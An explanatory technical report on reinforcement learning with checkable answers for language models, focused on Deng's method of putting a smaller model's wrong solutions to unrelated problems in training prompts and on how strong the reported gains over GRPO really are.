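# Training a language model to reason with another model's wrong solutions to different problems in its prompt

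## Background: reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and what it can add to a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the right ones. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with a stored one, and programming, where a program can run tests. It doesn't require anyone to write out worked solutions by hand. The developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have relied on the method heavily.

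*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, May 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model learned more mathematics from RLVR when every training prompt also included a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. It is not obvious why this should help. Any explanation has to start from what ordinary RLVR does to a model and where it has no effect. It also has to address an unsettled dispute over whether RLVR can make a model solve problems that were previously beyond its ability.

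### One training step

This report calls the model being trained the learner. For each problem, the learner samples a group of complete answers, usually 8 or 16, called rollouts. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ, and some may be right while others are wrong. The checking program gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0. It checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also gets a reward of 1.

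The training rule then turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. The most common rule is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The older standard, PPO, needed a second network of about the learner's own size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead:

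Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and a negative one lowers it. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move these probabilities. Because all tokens share one advantage, a correct first step in a failed solution is penalized as much as the error that made it fail.

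GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that both of its divisions distort the training. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens takes a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 500 tokens takes. The learner drifts toward long wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the learner. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and leaves

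Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards

Deng used Dr. GRPO with groups of 16. If one of the 16 rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.0625 = +0.9375 and each of the 15 wrong ones gets −0.0625. The advantages always sum to zero. Here, training pushes the model strongly toward the correct solution and weakly away from each wrong one. If all 16 rollouts are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

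| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Dr. GRPO advantage (right / wrong) | GRPO advantage (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +0.9375 / −0.0625 | +3.87 / −0.26 |
| 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 15 | +0.0625 / −0.9375 | +0.26 / −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how strongly a group of rollouts moves the learner. If k of G rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is σ = √(k(G−k))/G. A GRPO update equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones, while Dr. GRPO uses σ² as the multiplier. A group with one success in 16 counts about half as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, and a bit under a quarter as much under Dr. GRPO. Both rules give the most weight to problems the learner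 gets right about half the time.

Unanimous groups are common. If the learner solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which another team had recorded how often the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeds. They calculated that 44 percent of the problems would yield no update with groups of 8, 32 percent with groups of 16, and 17 percent with groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples other problems in their place. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded problems.

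The groups in which every sampled answer is wrong are the ones that matter for a learner's limits. They come from the problems where it has the most to gain, but ordinary RLVR cannot use them.

### Why the rollouts grow alike

The method depends on variety among rollouts, but it also reduces that variety. The usual measure is entropy, which describes how spread out the learner's probabilities are for the next token. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, H = −Σ p log p, summed over every token in the vocabulary. If five next tokens are equally likely, H is about 1.61. If one token has 99 percent of the probability and another has the remaining 1 percent, H is about 0.06, and almost every rollout gets the same token at that point.

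During RLVR, entropy tends to fall, most steeply early on, which researchers call entropy collapse. This happens because solutions that are already common are sampled more often, so they collect more reward and become more common still. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked this in the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 20 passes through one training set, with 8 rollouts per problem. The share of groups with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent, so most of the sampling ended up going to problems the model had nearly mastered. Accuracy on separate test problems stopped improving after about the fifth pass.

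### Another model's text as target or as context

All the training described so far is on-policy, meaning that the current version of the learner generated every token the update acts on. Text from any other source is off-policy, whether it comes from another model, a textbook or an old version of the learner. Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Shao and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from the current model. The two did about equally well at first, but the on-policy version later did clearly better.

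Off-policy text can enter training in two places, with very different effects. In *DeepSeekMath* many training methods appear as one formula, in which each token contributes a term of the form

weight × ∇ log π(token | problem, earlier tokens)

where π is the learner's probability for the token and ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise it. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens come from somebody else's solution and the weight is 1. The foreign text is then a target: training makes the learner more likely to write it, token by token, whether or not the learner would ever have written it unprompted. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a stronger model's solutions, works this way.

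The text can instead be context. It then sits in the prompt, to the right of the bar:

advantage × ∇ log π(learner's own token | problem, other text, earlier tokens)

The learner conditions on the text in its prompt, but the update does not train it to produce that text. This matters a lot when the text is wrong, because training on it as a target would teach the learner its mistakes directly. Mistakes in the prompt affect training only through what the learner then writes. The checker still judges that by its final answer, so copying from the prompt is reinforced only if it earns reward.

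Deng's wrong solutions, which Deng calls drafts, are context in this sense. They change the learner's input, while the rollouts and the loss remain the learner's own. In related work by Shen and colleagues, the learner continues from the opening part (a prefix) of a weaker model's solution and is rewarded according to how the whole solution turns out.

### Counting what a model can solve: pass@k

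Average accuracy is a poor guide to a model's limits, because on most single attempts a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries looks the same as one that never solves it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures coverage, the set of problems a model can solve given many samples.

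To estimate it, sample N answers to a problem, with N at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. Take four answers with one correct, and k = 2. There are C(4, 2) = 6 pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them miss the correct answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The more obvious calculation, which puts the observed success rate of 1/4 into 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, gives 0.4375, and it is too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the mean over its problems.

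At large k, pass@k becomes very sensitive to rare events. If a model answers a problem correctly only once in 2,048 samples, its estimated pass@1024 on that problem is exactly 0.5, even if the correct answer was a lucky guess after faulty reasoning.

Pass@k also gives a precise meaning to the claim that a model has "latent" reasoning. In this literature, a latent solution is one that the model can produce but rarely does. (Elsewhere, "latent reasoning" refers to reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words.) If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the problem is well within its coverage. Yet Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that 92.3 percent of groups of 8 rollouts will contain no correct one, and the same calculation gives 85 percent for groups of 16. GRPO gets no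 signal about the solution from these groups.

### Does RLVR only sharpen?

RLVR might sharpen a model, making solutions it can already reach more likely, or expand its coverage, making new problems solvable. Researchers have suspected that it mostly sharpens since GRPO was introduced in 2024, when Shao and colleagues found that their training improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k.

A year later, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a dispute. It compared models trained with RLVR against their base models, across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter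 base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Lucky guesses did not explain the base models' lead. On 25 hard grade-school problems that the base model answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time, reading its solutions by hand found at least one with proper reasoning for 24 of the problems. Six different RL algorithms gave much the same result. Lost entropy explained part of the narrowing, but the trained model still trailed at large k when its sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched the base model's. The evidence is thinner for the claim that the trained model's solutions were already probable under the base model, since it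 comes from responses to only two competition problems.

Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, had higher pass@k than its base model at every k plotted. So training on off-policy text can expand coverage, at least when a much stronger model wrote it. The comparison doesn't show what a weaker model's text could do, or what text could do as context instead of as a training target.

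Zhou's explanation for the narrowing is that all-wrong groups give no signal while updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters and lowering the entropy. A rare correct solution can therefore vanish before any group contains it. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that the lost solutions were to problems the base model solved rarely but recoverably, which is consistent with this explanation. Keeping the learner close to the base model on only those problems preserved the rare solutions and gave better pass@1 and coverage than plain GRPO.

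The most detailed case for sharpening is a token-by-token comparison in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). They took four pairs of base and RL-trained models, had the base model write solutions, and checked which token the trained model ranked first at each position. The two models' first choices differed at only 1 to 4 percent of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five, with an average rank just above 2. The base model was also less certain at these positions, where its entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL selects among the base model's options and adds no capability.

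They then swapped the trained model's preferred token into the base model's text at only those positions, and the base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. Random swaps did not help. The exact match is less decisive than it sounds, because both models always took their most likely token in this test, so replacing every token on which they disagree reproduces the trained model's text almost by construction. The informative result is how few replacements it took.

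Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. They built a cheap substitute for RL, ReasonMaxxer, which generates the base model's solutions once, for 50 problems it sometimes gets right, and trains the model only on the high-entropy tokens in them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it averaged 46.3 percent over six benchmarks, against 46.1 for a published RL-trained model, at an estimated cost of $5 instead of $600. Much of the gain came from penalizing wrong solutions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on correct solutions alone raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 29.8 to 39.8 percent, and adding the penalty raised it to 50.2. But all these scores come from one answer per problem or an average over single answers. They show how cheaply one can sharpen a model, and they do not measure coverage at large k.

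The strongest evidence for expansion comes from Chen and colleagues, who argue that the fall in coverage hides real gains. They took the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and retested them during training. A noticeable fraction became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so total coverage fell. Some of the gains could be due to chance, because a model with a true success rate of 0.2 percent on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time.

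An intervention makes the case firmer. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. They turned the idea into a method that puts most of its weight on problems with no correct rollout or only one:

| Percent solved | Base model | GRPO | Chen and colleagues' method |
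|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500, pass@256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

AIME is an American high-school competition, and these tests use 30 problems from each year, so the ten-point gain in the last row is three problems. The method scores a wrong answer −1 and does not subtract the group average, so a group of all wrong answers still pushes the model away from what it just wrote. Under GRPO or Dr. GRPO, the same group would contribute nothing. The result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can expand coverage, but weaker evidence that the standard recipe does so to any useful degree.

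Some of the improvement in pass@1 may not come from better reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored better when the checker accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, and they attributed part of the gain from short RLVR runs to answers appearing in the expected form. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that wrapping the question in a prompt template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's performance, and that RL then reversed the drop. Comparing a trained model with its base model is therefore unfair if the base model gets a prompt that lowers its performance.

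The two camps disagree less than their paper titles suggest, because they measure different things. Akgül and colleagues look at one token at a time, while coverage concerns whole solutions. Suppose a solution depends on ten uncertain choices, and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.2. Every correct token may well be among the model's top five, yet the model gets all ten right only about once in ten million attempts, far too rarely to show up at any k that anyone tests. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model solves the problem 35 percent of the time, even though every token it needs was already available to the base model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a similar account, in which success decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning, and practice on solvable problems strengthens the individual steps until the model can complete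 longer chains.

"Can solve" therefore always means "can solve within some number of samples". The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a rough consensus that RL sharpens performance where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behavior near the edge of its competence. It also cites a proof by Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht that algorithms of this family make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. In practice, a problem falls into this case when none of the groups sampled for it during training contains a correct answer. The learner can still improve on such a problem through what it learns from others. Otherwise, it has to sample different rollouts, and adding text to the prompt is one of the few ways to bring that about without changing the reward, the algorithm or the on-policy loss.

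## Placing a wrong solution to another problem in every training prompt

Deng puts the draft, a wrong solution to a different problem, between the problem to be solved and the space for the answer. The model has to solve its own problem with the draft in its prompt during training, but the prompt contains no draft at test time.

### Choosing the drafts

The training problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Deng set aside the 500 problems of MATH-500 for testing and, from the rest, kept the 8,888 problems at levels 3 to 5 for training.

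The draft model is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba. It generates 32 solutions to each problem, each at most 2,560 tokens long, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 so that they differ. It does this once, before training begins, and is not used again.

A program then searches the 32 solutions for wrong ones. In each, it first looks for an answer in the box that mathematics models put around final results. If there is none, it tries phrases such as "the answer is", then formulas in the running text, then lines that assign a value to a variable. A solution counts as wrong only if the answer found this way doesn't match the stored one. The program looks beyond the box because a rule that accepted only boxed answers would also label correct solutions without a box as wrong. Deng keeps one wrong solution per problem, chosen at random.

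If all 32 solutions to a problem pass this check, Deng takes one that fails the boxed-only rule or, if none does, any of the 32. A few of the "wrong" drafts may therefore be right. The paper doesn't report how many, but the fallbacks should matter only for problems that the draft model almost always solves. If it solves a problem 90 percent of the time, the chance that all 32 solutions are right is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. At 98 percent, the chance is 52 percent.

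A draft counts as wrong if its final answer is wrong, whether it contains one mistake among sound steps or is confused throughout. A wrong draft is unusual for the draft model on an easy problem but typical on a hard one.

### Shuffling them

Each problem then receives another problem's draft. Deng assigns them by a random derangement, a permutation that leaves nothing in its original place. If d(x) is the wrong draft written for problem x, and σ is the derangement, the training set consists of the pairs

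(x, d(σ(x))), with σ(x) ≠ x for every x

Ensuring that no problem gets its own draft back makes little practical difference. In an ordinary random shuffle, each of the 8,888 problems would have a 1 in 8,888 chance of getting its own draft, so on average only one would. The shuffle ignores topic, so a geometry problem may receive a draft about geometry or about probability.

The pairing is fixed and training goes through the problems only once, so the learner sees each problem with a single draft. All 16 rollouts for a problem share that draft, so their advantages compare responses to the same prompt, and no rollout gains an advantage from having a more helpful draft. The rollouts still differ because of random sampling, as in ordinary GRPO, and the draft can only change what the learner is likely to sample.

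### One prompt, from draft to update

Two invented problems are enough to follow the procedure. With only two, the derangement has to swap their drafts.

- **Divisors:** How many positive divisors does 72 have? Since 72 = 2³ × 3², the answer is (3 + 1)(2 + 1) = 12.
- **Balls:** A bag holds 3 red and 5 blue balls. You draw two without putting the first back. What is the probability that both are red? The answer is 3/8 × 2/7 = 3/28.

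Suppose the draft model forgets that the first ball has left the bag and arrives at 9/64 for the second problem. This wrong solution goes into the prompt for the divisor problem:

| Part of the prompt | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| "Problem:" | How many positive divisors does 72 have? | How many positive divisors does 72 have? |
| "Thinking:" | The first ball is red with probability 3/8. The second is red with probability 3/8. The answer is 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64. | N/A |
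| Instructions | A warning that the thinking section may contain errors, then a request for a step-by-step solution of the learner's own with a boxed final answer | The same |
| "Correct Solution:" | The learner writes from here | The learner writes from here |

The prompt does not include the question about the balls or any notice that the thinking belongs to a different problem. Its warning is only about errors, so the learner has to infer that the text is irrelevant.

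It now samples 16 rollouts. Say they end as follows:

| How the rollout ends | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, in a box | 5 | 1 | +0.625 |
| "The answer is 12", without a box | 1 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 6, from multiplying the exponents 3 and 2 | 7 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 9/64, copied from the draft | 2 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 3/28, the right answer to the ball problem | 1 | 0 | −0.375 |

Six of the 16 rollouts are right, so the mean reward is 0.375. The rollout that gives 12 without a box earns full reward because training uses the same lenient method to find answers as draft selection. Deng chose this method so that the learner would start earning rewards sooner. In testing, only a boxed answer counts, so the same rollout would score zero.

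The update acts on the tokens of these 16 rollouts. The draft is only context, so the learner is not trained to write "The second is red with probability 3/8".

Copying the draft's answer and correcting the draft both fail here. The rollout that noticed the missing ball and correctly worked out 3/28 received the same penalty as the two that copied 9/64. Unless the two problems happen to share an answer, neither the draft's conclusion nor a corrected version of it helps the learner. A useful technique in the draft could still help, and so could an opening remark that the thinking section is about something else. If the rollout then reached 12, the update would reinforce the remark along with the solution.

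### The training run

The learner is Mathstral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2024. Deng trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction to a matrix W is a product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the correction. Deng used rank 16 on all seven linear projections in each layer. The model card *Mathstral-7B · No draft (GRPO baseline)*, which Deng posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives α = 32 for no-draft GRPO, which doubles the correction before it is added. The resulting file is 167 megabytes, or about 42 million trained values at four bytes each, less than 1 percent of the model's size.

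Each step uses four problems with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 64. The 2,222 steps make one pass through the 8,888 problems and produce about 142,000 rollouts. The headline results come from the model saved at step 2,000, when it had seen 90 percent of the problems. Rollouts are limited to 4,096 tokens and prompts to 3,072. The prompt limit hardly matters, since only 6 of the 8,888 prompts exceed it in a comparison run with correct drafts, according to the card for *Mathstral-7B · Mismatched × Correct drafts*.

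The learning rate is constant at 5 × 10⁻⁶. There is no KL penalty, a common term that penalizes the learner for drifting from its starting point. The reward includes nothing for format, length or the quality of individual steps. The training script can add a bonus for correcting the draft and a penalty for copying it, but the Hugging Face card lists both as zero. So if the learner comes to ignore the drafts, it does so because ignoring them leads to more right answers.

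A run takes 30 hours or more on one Nvidia B200, a data-center GPU. Deng contrasts this with WizardMath, an earlier method that fine-tuned the same learner on synthesized solutions and then used PPO with two separately trained reward models. The mismatched-wrong recipe needs none of these, but it needs a second language model to write the drafts.

### Why the draft can disappear at test time

Training with one kind of prompt and testing with another usually lowers accuracy. Deng argues that the drop here is minimal because the bare problem is a "degenerate special case" of the training prompt. In training, the model solves problem x while the thinking section holds some text d, an attempt at a problem the model cannot see. The ordinary task is the same, but with nothing useful in d. A model that can solve x whatever d contains should also solve it when d is "N/A".

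The reward somewhat supports this argument. The correct answer to x never depends on d, so training favors solutions that stay correct whatever the thinking section contains. The rest of the template, including the warning about errors, is also identical in training and testing.

Although the test prompt is a special case of the training format, a model that does well with the drafts it has seen may still do worse without one. In mismatched-wrong training, the thinking section always holds a full solution attempt and never the text "N/A", so the model has not practiced on the test prompt, which is also usually much shorter. Deng tested all the trained models without drafts, so there are no scores with drafts for comparison, and the size of any loss is unknown.

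No-draft GRPO has "N/A" in the thinking section during both training and testing, so its prompt format doesn't change. The mismatched-wrong learner still scored higher on MATH-500, which indirectly suggests that any loss from removing the draft at test time is smaller than the gain from training with it.

The template matters more than the draft. Mathstral-7B has its own chat format, which marks where the user's message starts and ends, and according to the Hugging Face card for no-draft GRPO, the trained model generally does worse in that format. On AIME 2025, the mismatched-wrong learner's single-try accuracy was 5.66 percent with the training template and 3.37 percent in the chat format. Some of the learner's gain from training therefore depends on the wording of the prompt, even though the draft is dispensable.

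### In what sense the draft model is weaker

The title of Deng's paper calls the method "weak-to-strong elicitation". The phrase recalls earlier work by Collin Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. Deng's draft model supplies no labels and is in no sense a teacher. Whether it is weaker depends on the measure:

| | Mathstral-7B before training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
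|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| AIME 2024, single-try accuracy | 2.22% | 8.45% |
| AIME 2025, single-try accuracy | 0.81% | 3.82% |
| AIME 2026, single-try accuracy | 1.12% | 4.30% |
| Problems solved at least once in 4,096 tries, out of 90 | 68 | 66 |

On a single try, the "weak" model is right about four times as often as the "strong" one, but with thousands of tries the two solve nearly the same number of problems. The 2024 contest predates both models' release, so its problems may have been in their training data, but the single-try gap is just as wide on the later contests.

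The choice of prompt does not explain the gap. Deng tested Mathstral-7B in its own chat format and the draft model with the "N/A" template, but Mathstral-7B scored only slightly higher with that template, at 0.87 percent on AIME 2025 and 1.16 percent on AIME 2026. The comparison may even understate the draft model's performance, since Liu and colleagues found that this same Qwen model performed worse with a prompt template.

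The training problems come from MATH. Mathstral-7B scores 54.20 percent on MATH-500 before training, but Deng gives no figure for the draft model, so the paper does not show which model was better at this kind of problem.

Deng's description of the draft model as "smaller but more domain-trained" is more accurate than "weaker". Mathematical training can substantially improve a model's scores without increasing its size. In the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the largest base model, with 72 billion parameters, scores 66.8 on MATH, 15.7 points above the general-purpose Qwen2-72B. The small draft model comes from the same series, which was pretrained partly on mathematical text generated by a 72-billion-parameter model, ten times the learner's size.

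In one sense the learner is still the stronger model, because ordinary RLVR without drafts raises its single-try accuracy on AIME 2025 and 2026 above the draft model's. But Deng didn't train the draft model this way, so the experiments don't show which of the two could reach higher accuracy with RLVR.

All of Deng's drafts come from one Qwen model, which leaves open whether that model's expertise matters. Deng suggests that a model with more training in a field carries a record of "attempts, mistakes, and partial solutions" that the learner lacks, and that its drafts expose the learner to regions it would not otherwise explore. If so, drafts from a model that knew less mathematics than the learner might not help. But the expertise may be irrelevant, and any wrong solution to another problem would do. Using Mathstral-7B's own wrong solutions as drafts would help to separate these explanations,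 since that would keep the errors and the mismatch while removing the other model's knowledge.

Both models date from 2024 and are small by the standards of 2026. The limit of 4,096 tokens per solution is also short for a reasoning model, and Deng notes that tasks requiring much longer reasoning would need a different setup. Newer models have often already had far more mathematical training and reinforcement learning. Before this training, Mathstral-7B solved recent AIME problems in only about one in a hundred tries, so it had more room for easy improvement than newer models do.

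### Whether anyone has repeated it

Deng has released trained adapters on Hugging Face for the mismatched-wrong method, no-draft GRPO and two of the other comparison runs, along with the 8,888-problem dataset. The model cards include the training commands. Anyone with a suitable GPU could test the released models in hours or train a new one in a day or two.

No independent replication is known. The Deng paper's Hugging Face page has no comments and lists four models and one dataset that cite it, the same number Deng released. OpenTrain, a site that tracks code for research papers, recorded a repository with no stars, last updated on June 25, 2026, and found no other verified implementation. The current version of the paper still reports results for only one learner, one draft model and one subject. Rerunning Deng's code would show whether the reported gain is reproducible, but testing whether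 the method works beyond this pair of models would require a different pair.

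## Correct or wrong, same problem or another: the four-way comparison

A draft could affect training through its content or through its relation to the problem. To separate these effects, Deng trained the same learner with correct and with wrong drafts, each either matched (about the problem in the prompt) or mismatched (about a different one). The draft model, training problems and algorithm stayed the same. For the question of how many divisors 72 has, the thinking section of the prompt might contain any of these:

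| | Matched: about the divisors | Mismatched: about the red and blue balls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 = 2³ × 3², so there are 4 × 3 = 12 | 3/8 × 2/7 = 3/28 |
| Wrong | The exponents are 3 and 2, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 | 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 |

No-draft GRPO is the baseline. The mismatched-correct run also had a higher limit on total text length. According to its Hugging Face card, this was an oversight that affected only six prompts.

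### Results on MATH-500

The models decoded greedily, always choosing the most likely next token. The scores are from step 2,000 of training, except for matched-correct, for which Deng gives only the peak and the later level.

| Percent solved | All 500 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched-wrong | 71.98 | 90.00 | 91.56 | 85.52 | 69.84 | 44.48 |
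| No-draft GRPO | 70.82 | 96.98 | 88.22 | 86.48 | 67.34 | 41.79 |
| Matched-wrong | 70.36 | 88.84 | 86.67 | 87.43 | 67.19 | 43.13 |
| Mismatched-correct | 69.02 | 87.67 | 85.78 | 84.10 | 66.25 | 42.61 |
| Untrained learner | 54.20 | 90.70 | 76.67 | 64.76 | 52.34 | 20.90 |
| Matched-correct | peaks at 57.2, then falls to about 36 | – | – | – | – | – |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary GRPO. Mismatched-wrong training raises the learner's score by 17.78 points, while ordinary GRPO, which uses no drafts, raises it by 16.62. The draft accounts for the remaining 1.16 points, or about six problems out of 500.

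The six-problem gain over no-draft GRPO is a net figure. The mismatched-wrong learner solves about three more problems at level 2, three more at level 4 and four more at level 5, but one fewer at level 3 and three fewer at level 1, where it does no better than the untrained learner. The other two draft-trained models in the table also solve fewer level 1 problems than no-draft GRPO. Training with a draft and testing without one might cause this, but level 1 has only 43 problems, so a difference of three or four is weak evidence.

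In Deng's pass@k curves for MATH-500, mismatched-wrong also leads the other variants with up to 256 sampled attempts per problem.

Deng calls the pattern a "strict interaction effect" because mismatched-wrong is the only variant that beats no-draft GRPO. In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here, the two changes together add much less than the sum of their separate gains, which is the opposite of what the phrase suggests. From the collapsed matched-correct score of about 36, making the draft wrong adds 34 points, mismatching it adds 33, and doing both adds 36. Either change alone is almost enough to prevent the collapse, presumably because either one removes the right answer from the prompt. The case for combining them rests on the remaining two or three points.

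### How firm a lead of 1.2 points is

Deng reports the mismatched-wrong score as 71.98 ± 0.80 over ten seeds (a seed is the number that starts a program's random choices), but calls the 0.80 a 95 percent confidence interval in the main text and a standard deviation in the appendix. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, while a confidence interval shows how precisely the ten scores estimate the average.

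The reported p-value shows which label is right. Deng compares mismatched-wrong with matched-wrong, whose score is 70.36 ± 1.09, using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. If the ± figures are standard deviations, then

t = (71.98 − 70.36) / √(0.80²/10 + 1.09²/10) = 1.62 / 0.43 ≈ 3.8

This gives p ≈ 0.0015, the value in the paper. If the figures were 95 percent intervals, p would be about 0.015. So 0.80 is a standard deviation. The 95 percent interval is 2.26 × 0.80/√10, or about ±0.57, so the average is more precise than the wrong label suggests.

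The paper gives no p-value for the lead over no-draft GRPO, although that lead matters more for deciding whether to use drafts. The same calculation gives p ≈ 0.003 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.9 points.

Deng doesn't say whether the ten seeds are separate training runs or repeated evaluations of one trained model. The p-values test whether the method reliably produces a better model only if the seeds are training runs. Otherwise, they test only whether one trained model scores higher than another. The evidence favors repeated evaluation. The untrained learner has "seeds" too, although it has no training run to vary, and the Hugging Face cards for no-draft GRPO and mismatched-correct each list one training seed, 42. Ten training runs of each of the four variants that did not collapse would also have taken about 50 days on one GPU, at 30 hours a run.

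Repeated evaluation can produce some spread even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a GPU may change the order of addition when the batch of prompts changes. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the solution then differs. In an illustrative test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered one prompt alone and then in a batch of eight identical prompts. The two greedy answers diverged at the 58th token.

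This effect is large enough to account for Deng's spread. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With greedy decoding in the common 16-bit format BF16, MATH-500 scores had standard deviations of 0.83 to 1.59 points. The four variants in Deng's comparison have standard deviations of 0.74 to 1.09 at step 2,000. The match is only suggestive, because Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware more than one person with one GPU would.

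The scores at later checkpoints (saved copies of the model) also point to a single run:

| Training step | No-draft GRPO | Matched-wrong | Mismatched-wrong | Lead over no-draft GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 70.82 | 70.36 | 71.98 | 1.16 |
| 2,050 | 68.90 | 68.88 | 71.34 | 2.44 |
| 2,100 | 70.16 | 68.64 | 71.40 | 1.24 |
| 2,150 | 70.04 | 68.54 | 71.08 | 1.04 |
| 2,200 | 67.90 | 69.16 | 70.22 | 2.32 |

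The no-draft average drops by 1.9 points in the first 50 steps and by 2.1 in the last 50. A single run can easily move this much, but an average over ten separate runs should be steadier unless all ten got worse at the same time.

The untrained learner's scores fit this explanation less well, because they correspond to a whole number of problems at every level, such as 39 of 43 at level 1 and 28 of 134 at level 5. Ten evaluations with rounding noise would be unlikely to average to a whole number every time. Perhaps Deng evaluated this model only once. If all ten evaluations gave identical results, something other than rounding noise would have to explain the trained models' spread, and separate training runs would be the obvious candidate.

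If each variant was trained only once, the p-values don't account for random variation between training runs, which can be considerable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, with average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range can't be used as an estimate for Mathstral-7B, because the kind of model and the task were different. But a 1.2-point gap between two single runs could plausibly come from random variation in training.

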